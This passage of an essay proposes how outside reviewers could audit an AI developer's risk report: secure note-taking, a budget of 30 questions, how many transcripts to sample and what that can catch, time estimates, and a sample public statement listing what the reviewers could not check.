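Reviewers could take as many notes as they liked and keep them in a locker at the site, to which only they had the key. They could take their verdicts, page references and draft statement off site once the supervisor had checked these for secrets. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the documents they read, so that a regulator could follow up the references later.

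The reviewers could ask 30 questions, slightly more than METR asked in March, and the developer would have two working days to answer each. It could refuse to answer, but the reviewers could publish how many questions it refused and what each was about.

This deadline makes a two-week review possible. METR's March review took three weeks from the first draft of the report to the final version of the review, and the 2025 review took ten, both with several rounds of revision. If an answer is late, the reviewers should list the question as unanswered and finish on time.

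The transcripts are the weakest part of the plan. The reviewers could read 60 in ten hours, at ten minutes each. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that appeared in one transcript in 20, but only about a 6% chance if it appeared in one in 1,000.

The whole review would take about 130 hours of the reviewers' time, 70 of the supervisor's and perhaps 100 of the developer's. That is roughly a quarter of the time METR alone spent on its study of acceleration at Anthropic. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a panel to need only 40 to 60 hours for a paper, but a paper usually contains fewer claims than a risk report.

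They also suggest that the panel publish a statement of 200 to 500 words, which is a sensible length for the room's closing statement too. For an imaginary model, the main part might read:

> We agree that the conclusion follows from the test results. We did not rerun any tests, so we do not know whether the results are correct. We recalculated 14 figures and found one error, which the developer has fixed. The developer answered 26 of our 30 questions. It would not tell us how much computing power it had used, so we could not check its claim that this model is similar to the last one. We read 60 of 8,000 transcripts and would probably have missed a problem that occurs in one in 1,000. Our findings apply to the model in use on 1 March. They lapse if the developer trains the model further or gives it access to new tools.

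The last two sentences follow advice from Brundage and colleagues, who want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold. The developer could ask the reviewers to remove a secret from the statement, but not to shorten the list of things they could not check.
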